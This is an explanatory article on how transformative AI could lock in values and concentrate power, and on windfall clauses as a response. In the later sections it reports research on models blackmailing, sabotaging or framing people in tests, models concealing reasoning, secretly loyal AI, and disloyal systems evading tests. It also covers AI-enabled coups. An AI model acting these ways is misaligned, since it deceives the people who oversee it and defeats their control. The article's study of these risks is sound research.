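# Value lock-in from transformative AI, and windfall clauses as a response

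## What value lock-in and windfall clauses are

Value lock-in is an event after which a civilisation's powerful actors will very probably hold only a small subset of the values that were possible for them before. A windfall clause is a binding promise, made in advance by an AI company, to give away part of any extremely large profits. The idea of lock-in comes from philosophers concerned with the very long-term future, and the windfall clause comes from AI governance researchers concerned with who will own the proceeds of automation. The link between them is the fear that a company that grew rich enough from AI might turn its wealth into power, and then use the AI to keep that power more or less for ever.

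Both ideas concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the writing on lock-in more specifically assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. AGI would almost certainly be transformative, but AI could transform an economy while remaining worse than people at many tasks.

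Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, and nobody has a general solution to it. Lock-in could happen whether or not the problem is solved. If AI systems grow more capable and more numerous without much progress on alignment, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think humanity could permanently lose power to them, which would itself be lock-in. If alignment succeeds, whoever directs the systems gains a workforce that does not age or defect. Windfall clauses are meant for the case where alignment succeeds, since a company is unlikely to make a fortune from AI it cannot direct.

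### Defining lock-in

Path dependence is the lasting influence that early events often have on later ones. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* defines an effect as path dependent if it could easily not have happened had history gone differently. Lock-in is the extreme form, where the influence lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

The idea of value lock-in developed over about two decades. *What is lock in*, a survey from Formation Research, which works on lock-in risks, starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2005 described a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Riedel's notes of 2021 added that if an AGI singleton has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in. The philosopher William MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to the subject, comparing society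 to molten glass that people can still shape but that may at some point cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) points out that this picture rests on contentious claims, including that society is fairly plastic now and that history tends to run from early plasticity to later rigidity.

Writers disagree about how strictly to define value lock-in. The EA Forum's entry *Value lock-in* gives the strictest definition, requiring that the values which determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Under the philosopher Toby Ord's slightly weaker definition, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. His book *The Precipice* (2020) deals with existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of that potential, and extinction is only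 the most obvious way this can happen. Ord describes the loss as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", including one in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't use this definition, because "almost impossible" doesn't specify who would be trying to make the change. For example, a government might be staffed by AI systems whose designers gave them a strong aversion to amending the constitution. The systems would be physically able to amend it but never would. Whether change is impossible or just won't happen depends on whether the systems' own choices count as options, and it is hard to see what would settle that.

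Their alternative definition uses probability instead of ability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Values are locked in by an event if many different values might have ended up guiding powerful actors before it, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. For example, if ten rival moral outlooks each have a 10% chance of prevailing, and after a war or treaty one of them has a 99% chance, values have been locked in, even if someone could in principle reverse this. Lock-in doesn't have to be permanent, but it must last for at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is. They would count a lock-in that ended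 after a billion years in an encounter with aliens.

The probabilities in this definition are those that a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Even this observer would treat some things as random, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people. If a less informed person says that an institution is 50% likely to be very stable, they mean there is an even chance that the observer would be confident of its survival.

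The two definitions differ most clearly in the case of a single all-powerful ruler, who can easily change the shape of society while the ruler's subjects find it almost impossible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would call such a regime stable against everything except one person's decisions, and whether its values are locked in depends on how predictable those decisions are. Power can therefore become entrenched before values do, as in a scenario they describe where a group first makes society stable in other respects and then settles on its values over hundreds of years, with no sharp moment of lock-in. Other writers apply the term to both power and values. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in* uses it to cover who is in power as well as which religions or ideologies dominate.

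As its proposers admit, the probabilistic definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled views of a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and is still willing to listen. Lock-in in this sense is not always bad. A permanent guarantee of basic human rights would qualify, and some lasting arrangement may be necessary to keep worse values out. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to guard against lock-in could easily become the cause of it. The probabilistic definition is still the more convenient of the two for judging a policy such as the windfall clause, because one can ask how far the policy shifts the odds without first deciding who could undo what.

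### The origin of the windfall clause

Bostrom also contributed the second idea. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry credits him with the first proposal, near the end of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI far more capable than people. He proposed a moral norm, the common good principle, that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought this was compatible with commerce. A company could distribute profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above it equally among all people. Since any given company was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling, the promise would cost almost nothing. Bostrom suggested that states could similarly agree to share the excess if one country's output ever passed, say, 90% of the world's.

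That last example shows how extreme a concentration he had in mind. A country in that position would come close to what the later literature calls a dominant institution, meaning a government or other body with uncontested military and economic power.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, turned the suggestion into a proposal for a contract. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the project, presented it in a 2019 talk as serving the common good principle, and stressed that the clause should be legally binding rather than just an agreement in principle. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), published in January of that year, gave the full proposal, including the clause's terms, its legal basis and the objections to it. OpenAI helped fund the work.

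A company that agrees to the clause is a signatory. The amount it owes depends on its windfall profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues define as yearly profits, before income tax, of about 1% of gross world product (GWP) or more. GWP is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It was about $86 trillion in 2018, so the threshold that year was roughly $860 billion. Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company of 2018, made about $111 billion, and the researchers found no company in history that had reached the threshold.

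A formula called the windfall function sets how much the company pays at each level of profit. In the 2020 version, the company pays a share of its profits that rises as they grow, whereas Bostrom proposed that it hand over everything above the ceiling. The money goes to a distributor, a body that spends it or passes it on. The nearest public equivalent is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund usually built from a windfall such as oil revenue. Such a fund serves the citizens of one state, while the clause is meant to benefit people everywhere.

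According to *FHI Report*, the forum post that announced the proposal, the clause should take effect before any individual company has a serious prospect of such profits. A company that expects them has much more to lose by signing.

### From profits to permanent power

The proposed link between value lock-in and windfall clauses is that AI profits concentrate in a few companies, the wealth gives its owners political and cultural power, and the owners then find a way to make that power permanent.

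O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why profits from AI might be concentrated. Automation can move income from wages to the owners of capital, who are already a small group. AI may also be a natural oligopoly, an industry whose costs leave room for only a few sellers, because large firms have economies of scale and can serve each additional customer very cheaply. And if AI systems can apply what they learn in one field to another, a company has reason to work in many fields. None of this is certain. The paper notes that economists are far from agreement, and that if skills transfer poorly between fields, AI might produce a separate monopoly in each industry rather than a global giant.

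The argument that wealth leads to power relies on evidence from existing democracies, including a 2013 study by Benjamin Page and colleagues. The study is cited as finding that the policy preferences of very wealthy Americans are more likely to become law, even though those preferences differ from most people's. This supports the general claim that money buys influence, but it is weaker evidence of how much influence a single company would have if it earned a hundredth of the world's output, since no such company has existed.

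Permanence is the hardest of the three to establish. O'Keefe and colleagues write that if a stable global monopoly or oligopoly in AI services emerges, the shareholders of AI firms could have disproportionate influence over society, "potentially for a long time". But their endnote cites evidence against this, from a study that found publicly traded companies typically have a half-life of about a decade, whatever their sector. At that rate, only about one company in a thousand would last a century, whereas value lock-in concerns millions of years.

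Ordinary corporate dominance is therefore not enough for lock-in without some reason to think that AI would break the historical pattern. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI systems could avoid the deaths, coups and value drift (unintended change over time in the aims of a person, AI system or institution) that have undone human regimes. But their claim that such an institution could survive for millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. A company with profits of 1% of gross world product would be enormously rich but still far from having that level of support.

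The 2020 report itself makes the whole argument, but only in passing. It focuses first on people whom AI leaves unable to find paid work, then on inequality. It covers the political danger in one short paragraph, at the end of a list of reasons why extreme inequality is undesirable.

O'Keefe and colleagues return to entrenchment when answering a sceptic who asks how a promise can be cheap for companies and valuable to the public. Their answer rests partly on discounting. Shareholders care much less about a payment due in forty years than about one due tomorrow, but a lasting concentration of wealth and power would make the long-term future worse by almost the same amount whether it began soon or late. The public should therefore discount that harm much less steeply than shareholders discount the payment. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the clause would reduce entrenched power,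 and the clause distributes money without distributing control of the AI. O'Keefe acknowledged in the 2019 talk that the project did not address who should control AGI. The three-step link is best treated as a hypothesis.

Transformative AI is no longer a remote prospect, as AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Under the 2020 windfall clause formula, a company owes nothing until its yearly profits pass 0.1% of gross world product, about $86 billion in 2018, so a promise made early costs little. O'Keefe and colleagues called getting companies to commit time-sensitive, because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall will be less likely to sign.

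## How AI could hold a set of values fixed

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed argument that AI could keep a set of values fixed for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is feasible, meaning that well-resourced people who wanted it could develop the technology to achieve it. They say much less about whether anyone will try, so one can accept their argument and still think lock-in unlikely. They assume AI of roughly human ability, because they don't think the argument depends on anything smarter, and they allow that the stabilising technology might arrive some time after AGI.

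### Why past regimes did not last

No government has lasted for anything close to a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four causes of past instability and argue that each could stop applying.

Foreign intervention is one way regimes have ended. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich fell after twelve years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

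A world government would have no foreign rivals. No such government has ever existed, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this weak evidence about the future, since the technology to run one is recent. They claim only that a large enough part of the world could set one up if it wanted to. AI might make that easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that one country could outgrow all the others combined, or that major powers could agree to stronger global government to manage very fast technological change. These powers might also sign treaties that bind their automated armies, and the treaties could hold even if all the signatories came to regret them.

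Ageing is another cause, because successors eventually replace ageing rulers and may want different things. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so extending rulers' lives might not achieve much by itself. AI systems would not age, and no accident or assassin could destroy a system with copies in many places.

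New technology can also change which values succeed. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end once a civilisation had invented every major technology. They might end much sooner if one coalition was already dominant and could produce as many loyal AI workers as it liked, since an invention would then have to give its opponents an enormous advantage to threaten its dominance.

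The last cause is rebellion. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces join them or stand aside, which loyal AI soldiers would not do. Rebels would have to defeat the AI soldiers, and they would fail if the regime was strong enough.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't claim this list is complete. The list shows that the short lives of past regimes are poor evidence that a regime run by AI couldn't last, but they still need to explain how such a regime would work.

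### Storing values in minds

A regime that wants to keep its values needs a record detailed enough to settle questions its founders never considered. Written texts are not detailed enough. The Bible still influences the world, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they think about a new technology.

With AGI, an institution could store a mind instead of a text. The mind might be a whole-brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length and learned what they meant by, say, "preserving democracy". When a new question came up, the institution would start the stored mind from its original state, describe the situation and ask for a ruling. The method would work for many values, including a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion, or a rule that all major decisions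 be democratic.

The same idea could apply to the whole workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workers with fresh copies.

### Correcting errors

Stored data degrades as hardware fails, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If there are five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least three copies are. There are ten ways to pick three out of five, and any given three are all wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, so the majority errs about once in 100,000 cases. Each additional pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of nearly thirty, so with eleven copies the majority errs about once in two billion cases.

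Computation is harder to protect than storage, because an error in one step feeds into the next. The mathematician John von Neumann's remedy, from the 1950s, is to perform each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. If a computation has w steps, the chance of error at each step must be well below 1 in w for the whole computation to be reliable. Since repetition reduces errors exponentially, the number of repetitions per step only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of w. The protected computation therefore takes about w log w operations instead of w. For example, a computation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as many repetitions per step as one with a million.

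These error-correction methods require digital data, which nearly all AI systems already use, and they require errors to be independent. It is fair to assume that small hardware faults are independent, but not the errors caused when a meteor destroys a whole computer. An institution would therefore keep copies of its data at distant sites and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then erase its values.

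### Preventing drift

Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but a program that learns could run correctly and still end up with different values. If designers could keep an AI system's goals in a separate file that learning never changed, protecting that file would be enough. But human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which experience can change, and the same may be true of AGI. Even an explicit goal relies on other concepts, and the goal may change if the system comes to understand those concepts differently.

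Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore ask how an institution could stay loyal to its values even if some of its AI systems did not. The simplest tool is to reset a system to an earlier, well-tested state, which the institution can do as often as it likes. A newly reset system has had no time to drift, but it also lacks anything learned after that earlier state, which makes it useless for work that depends on accumulated knowledge, such as research.

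They suggest supervision for that kind of work. A researcher might spend months on a problem while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new result. The copies might not know whether every decision was the best one, but they would only need to stop catastrophic ones.

The institution would also keep testing its systems in simulated situations, particularly high-stakes ones such as an invitation to join a coup. Testers at least as capable as the system would know whether anything in the simulation revealed that it wasn't real. However, a disloyal system could wait before acting for a signal that no tester can produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. The proposed answer is to supervise a system closely whenever it encounters something unprecedented, and to use transparency tools that read its goals from its internal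 computations.

A system that changes its mind has not necessarily drifted, since it may simply have learned something. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three warning signs of drift: the system clearly contradicts the original values, a less-informed copy rejects its reasoning after being given a fair summary, or its conclusions depend on the order in which the arguments were presented. Before a major decision, the institution could start many copies of the original judge, brief each one differently and have them discuss the case. A majority vote would then remove any drift that was effectively random.

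If some argument kept dividing or corrupting the judges, the institution could refuse to consider it. It would choose a safe but inferior option and use simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it out in future. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy, or all technological and social change. Incoherent values could then last indefinitely because nobody would be allowed to examine them. This option could work even if AI cannot learn without drifting, because an institution that stops learning avoids most of the problem.

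Resetting and stress-testing AI systems could also be seriously wrong if the systems are conscious. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge this but point out that the concern might not deter an unscrupulous ruler.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Voting doesn't correct errors that all the copies share. If one case in a thousand involves a bad argument that persuades every copy, the majority will be wrong in at least one case in a thousand, however many copies vote. This is why the proposal uses votes only to correct random drift and gives the copies different backgrounds.

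Research on current models suggests that shared errors are normal. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to accept or reject items such as factual claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs. When they sampled one model repeatedly with some randomness, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes made almost no difference. This is harsher than a fair test of the lock-in proposal would be, because the samples had identical backgrounds.

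Using different models helped, but less than one might hope, as errors of open models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. Li and Hai calculate the error rate that remains however many voters join as Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is the probability that each voter is right, ρ is the correlation between voters, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters that are right 99% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of about 1 in 750 however many vote, while five independent voters of the same quality would reach 1 in 100,000.

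A majority vote of several models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

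There is also little sign that better models will solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and warned that this makes AI less effective at supervising other AI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

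Discussion between copies may not restore their independence either. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns. The conversations moved towards an end state characteristic of the model, even when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. The paper also describes Anthropic's earlier finding that copies of its model Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols in more than 90% of conversations. These experiments show that copies can drift together, and a vote among those copies would not reveal the drift. However, the experiments mostly measured the style and content of text, so they don't show that the models' values changed.

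An institution would therefore have to rely more on supervisors that had not seen the corrupting argument. This is a safeguard because even an identical system would not have been swayed by an argument it had not seen. It fails if a short summary of the argument is just as persuasive, which would leave censorship as the institution's only option.

### Defending a dominant institution

The rest of the argument concerns threats from outside the institution's own AI systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume here that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, and leave open who might obtain it.

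Natural disasters would threaten a civilisation of machines less than they threaten the present one. Ord estimates about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster causes an existential catastrophe. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a million years is about 63%. But AI systems don't catch biological diseases, and large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants. Machines with nuclear power or several years of stored energy could survive that. Their civilisation would have to leave Earth eventually, since the ageing sun will end complex life here in one or two billion years.

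Human opponents could do little by refusing to work, because loyal AI systems would do every essential job. The opponents would have to attack, and the institution could use AI to watch them. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, but the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. A hundredfold fall would bring the annual cost below $900.

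Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapms of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving to settle parts of space it didn't control. It could also keep elections, since a regime can prevent revolutions and still let people change policy by voting.

Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world. Identical copies have identical security flaws, so keeping them on different continents doesn't help. They also make an exception for an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than the institution when the two met, though the models they cite put such a meeting billions of years away.

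### The easier version of alignment

All of this assumes that the institution's AI systems are aligned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires only a relatively simple version of alignment. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. The systems could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors. And their values would only have to be close to the founders', since a ruler might rather have one imperfect handover to an AI system than an endless series of them to human successors.

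The point about expense is the weakest, because it holds only after the institution has become dominant. Until then, its founders compete with others who may use faster, less safe systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if AGI spreads before anyone has solved alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards.

Recent research gives some support to the claim that developers can put chosen values into a model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an Anthropic model in situations that tempted it to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on thousands of examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%, but adding the ethical reasons for the behaviour to the examples reduced it to about 3%. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through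 later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

Training may also instill values more deeply if it introduces them early. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) added short moral reflections to about 10% of the documents from which small models first learned language. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in that material, these models chose the risky option less often than models that saw the same reflections only near the end of this stage. The gap grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 with a larger model and more data. Even the larger model was tiny by commercial standards, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

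Further training can undo this work. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that compassion towards animals, which researchers had trained into one small model, survived later training in coding but not in some other subjects. Training a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, though researchers still disagree about why it happens. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as more brittle because it depends on superficial features of the data, such as the length of responses. Its experiments also moved models repeatedly between misaligned and realigned behaviour, which casts doubt on how stable either state is.

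An institution could avoid these effects by never retraining its models, but the new information they take in while working can also change what they say and do. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%, and both shifted their behaviour in about 40%. Models can also shift when nobody is trying to persuade them. In the same study, Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after merely reading long texts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that three models drifted away from their usual character in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the philosophy of AI.

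A reset reverses this kind of drift completely, because the underlying model hasn't changed. This strongly supports Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument. But a newly reset worker has to find out what its predecessor was doing, and it can pick up the predecessor's drift in the process. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise the profits of a simulated investment fund, then sent them messages pressing them to favour low emissions instead. All but the oldest model kept to the goal for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from a run in which the oldest had already drifted, many continued in its direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. An institution would therefore have to protect its records and instructions as carefully as its models.

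Tests can also mislead developers. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on situations like those in a test improved its score without reducing misbehaviour in other tests, so a developer could easily think a problem was solved when it was only hidden. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports insiders' accounts that the companies' most advanced models are hard to control in internal tests and sometimes conceal their reasoning or invent a cover story for it. A dominant institution could keep using weaker systems that its testers understood, but competing companies don't really have that option.

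Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the models was built to keep its values permanently. The results are consistent with the claim that an institution could control AI systems that it froze, reset often and used for familiar tasks. They give much less support to the claim that it could control systems that kept learning. The experiments that lasted only a few dozen steps also provide little evidence about whether values would stay fixed for a million years.

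### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution are solid, but they are less sure about aligning AI systems and preventing drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, though they can't show that they have ruled out every source of change.

They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and might bring encounters with aliens or physical events that nobody can now predict. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they suggest giving at least a 20% probability that this is feasible. It is less likely to happen than to be feasible, because someone would also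 have to gain enough power, choose to use it this way and succeed.

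## How developers or owners could come to entrench their values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave open how anyone would gain uncontested power. Someone could do so by owning the AI systems that earn most of the world's income, or by using AI to take over a government. A developer might also shape what people believe without ruling anyone, by deciding how a widely used model answers moral and political questions.

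### How AI could move income from workers to owners

A country's income goes partly to workers, as wages and benefits, and partly to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Whether AI raises capital's share depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

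In the standard model, when capital per worker grows by a factor of g, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of g^((σ − 1)/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and labour 60%, and capital per worker then quadruples. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio doubles and capital's share rises to about 57%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio falls to a quarter of its original value and capital's share drops to about 14%, because extra machines are worth little without people to run them.

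*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that AI will push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. The essay responds to Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, and a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. When rich people accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. But if robots can build and run other robots, labour no longer limits production, and capital's share approaches 100%.

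The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. It could do so if machines were perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people had even a comparative advantage. Otherwise, capital would have to keep growing without limit, and its return after depreciation would have to stay permanently above the 3–5% a year that savers require. A shortage of land or energy could prevent that, as could rapid progress in AI, which makes old equipment obsolete. A computer that loses half its value in a year must earn more than half its price in that year before its owner makes any profit. Albrecht thinks capital's share could instead settle at 60% or 70%, still far above its historical range.

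Workers' share of income could fall in this way even as they become richer. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, while labour's share falls by about 1%. More AI reduces wages only if the elasticity is above roughly 3. Labour's share probably matters more than wages in determining who gains power, because political influence depends partly on how much one can spend compared with others.

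People might also keep paying for human work because a human does it, as they do at concerts. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, shows that even a weak preference for human work could keep labour's share of income high. In his example, a person's wellbeing is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can therefore add up to ten units of wellbeing, and human-made goods only up to one. But machines can multiply while the number of workers stays the same. Each doubling of K eventually cuts the value of one more machine-made good by over half, so people spend a growing part of their income on human work, and labour's share rises towards 100%.

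Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to end up near zero. Other things will stay scarce too, including natural beaches and patented inventions, and rivals may spend without limit on contests such as wars. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and people may prefer to spend it on much better machine-made entertainment. US wages in arts, entertainment and recreation now total less than 0.6% of GDP. Even if labour kept a larger share than he expects, a few star performers might receive most of it, leaving influence almost as concentrated.

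### Labour's share today

Labour's share of US output fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). Fortune (2026) gave 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, a record low at the time. The average for this decade is about 55.6%, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 the share was 1.6% lower than a year before, a fall of slightly less than one percentage point, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

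Another measure is pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) puts this share at 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The article puts labour's share at about 58% in 1970.

These figures are consistent with the early stages of a shift towards capital, but they don't show that AI is causing one. A fall of eight points in 56 years is slow, and most of it came before modern AI. Daily Sabah attributes the long decline to weaker unions and manufacturing jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats the economist Matthew Rognlie's warning that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from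 housing and firms charging higher markups. It also describes the size of the key elasticity as contested, and questions whether a whole economy has a single stable elasticity.

### From wealth to lasting influence

A high capital share could entrench a small group only if ownership were very concentrated and stayed that way. Economists measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital gained equally from automation, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

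Company shares would probably gain more value than family homes, and they are distributed even less equally. About 42% of Americans own no shares, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, held 19% of US corporate capital when the essay appeared, up from 8% in 2000, though such companies can later open to ordinary investors by going public, as Anthropic has since done.

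Large fortunes have usually broken up over time because heirs spend them or new entrepreneurs overtake them. Trammell and Patel expect both processes to weaken. AI systems would take over the work of entrepreneurs, and those systems would belong to existing owners. Founders could also leave their money to trusts that prevent heirs from spending it. AI might make such trusts more reliable, since an AI system may be easier to bind to a policy than a person is. An AI trustee could follow the founder's wishes for as long as its values could be kept fixed. In the long run, most wealth would belong to those who started out richest, saved the most and invested for maximum growth.

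That process would select for owners who care about accumulating wealth, but it wouldn't determine their religion or politics. A thousand immensely rich families could still hold many different values. Ownership therefore seems more likely to lock in who has power than a particular set of values, unless the owners agree with each other or one of them defeats the rest.

It is also unclear how much of the wealth would go to AI companies. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a foreign owner of AI eventually buys a country's entire capital stock, because the model has no foreign trade and the owner can buy only the country's assets. Allowing for trade produces a range of outcomes instead.

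The owners would also have to stop governments from taxing or breaking up their fortunes. According to one theory, democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to workers, who could easily organise. If AI did their jobs, workers would lose that power and might then lose political power too. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. Redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work. But taxing capital would harm growth more than it does today, and owners could move their capital abroad to avoid the tax. Trammell and Patel also argue that ordinary people could keep some power because AI may spread the ability to do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. That is a fragile basis for democracy, since any government would have good reason to take such abilities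 away, and a dominant institution with AI surveillance might succeed.

### Seizing power with AI

A coup normally depends on many people. Soldiers have to take part or stand aside, officials have to keep the state running afterwards, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They worry about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, among others.

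The most basic concern is that AI systems will replace people who could have refused an order. A government might automate its armed forces and civil service for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival. If the systems obeyed whoever was in charge, that person would no longer need much human support. The danger depends on how designers make the systems respond to illegal orders. A robot army that obeyed the law instead of its commander could make a coup harder than it is now.

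Someone could also build AI systems that were secretly loyal to one person or a small group. Such a system would behave normally in tests and everyday work, but serve them when it had the chance. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they might pass the loyalty on, and it could spread to any organisation that bought the products. But whoever built the first system would have to train the loyalty into it without colleagues noticing, and the loyalty would have to last through later training. Current experiments give conflicting evidence about how well trained-in values survive. They also show that developers can think they have fixed a problem when it is only hidden.

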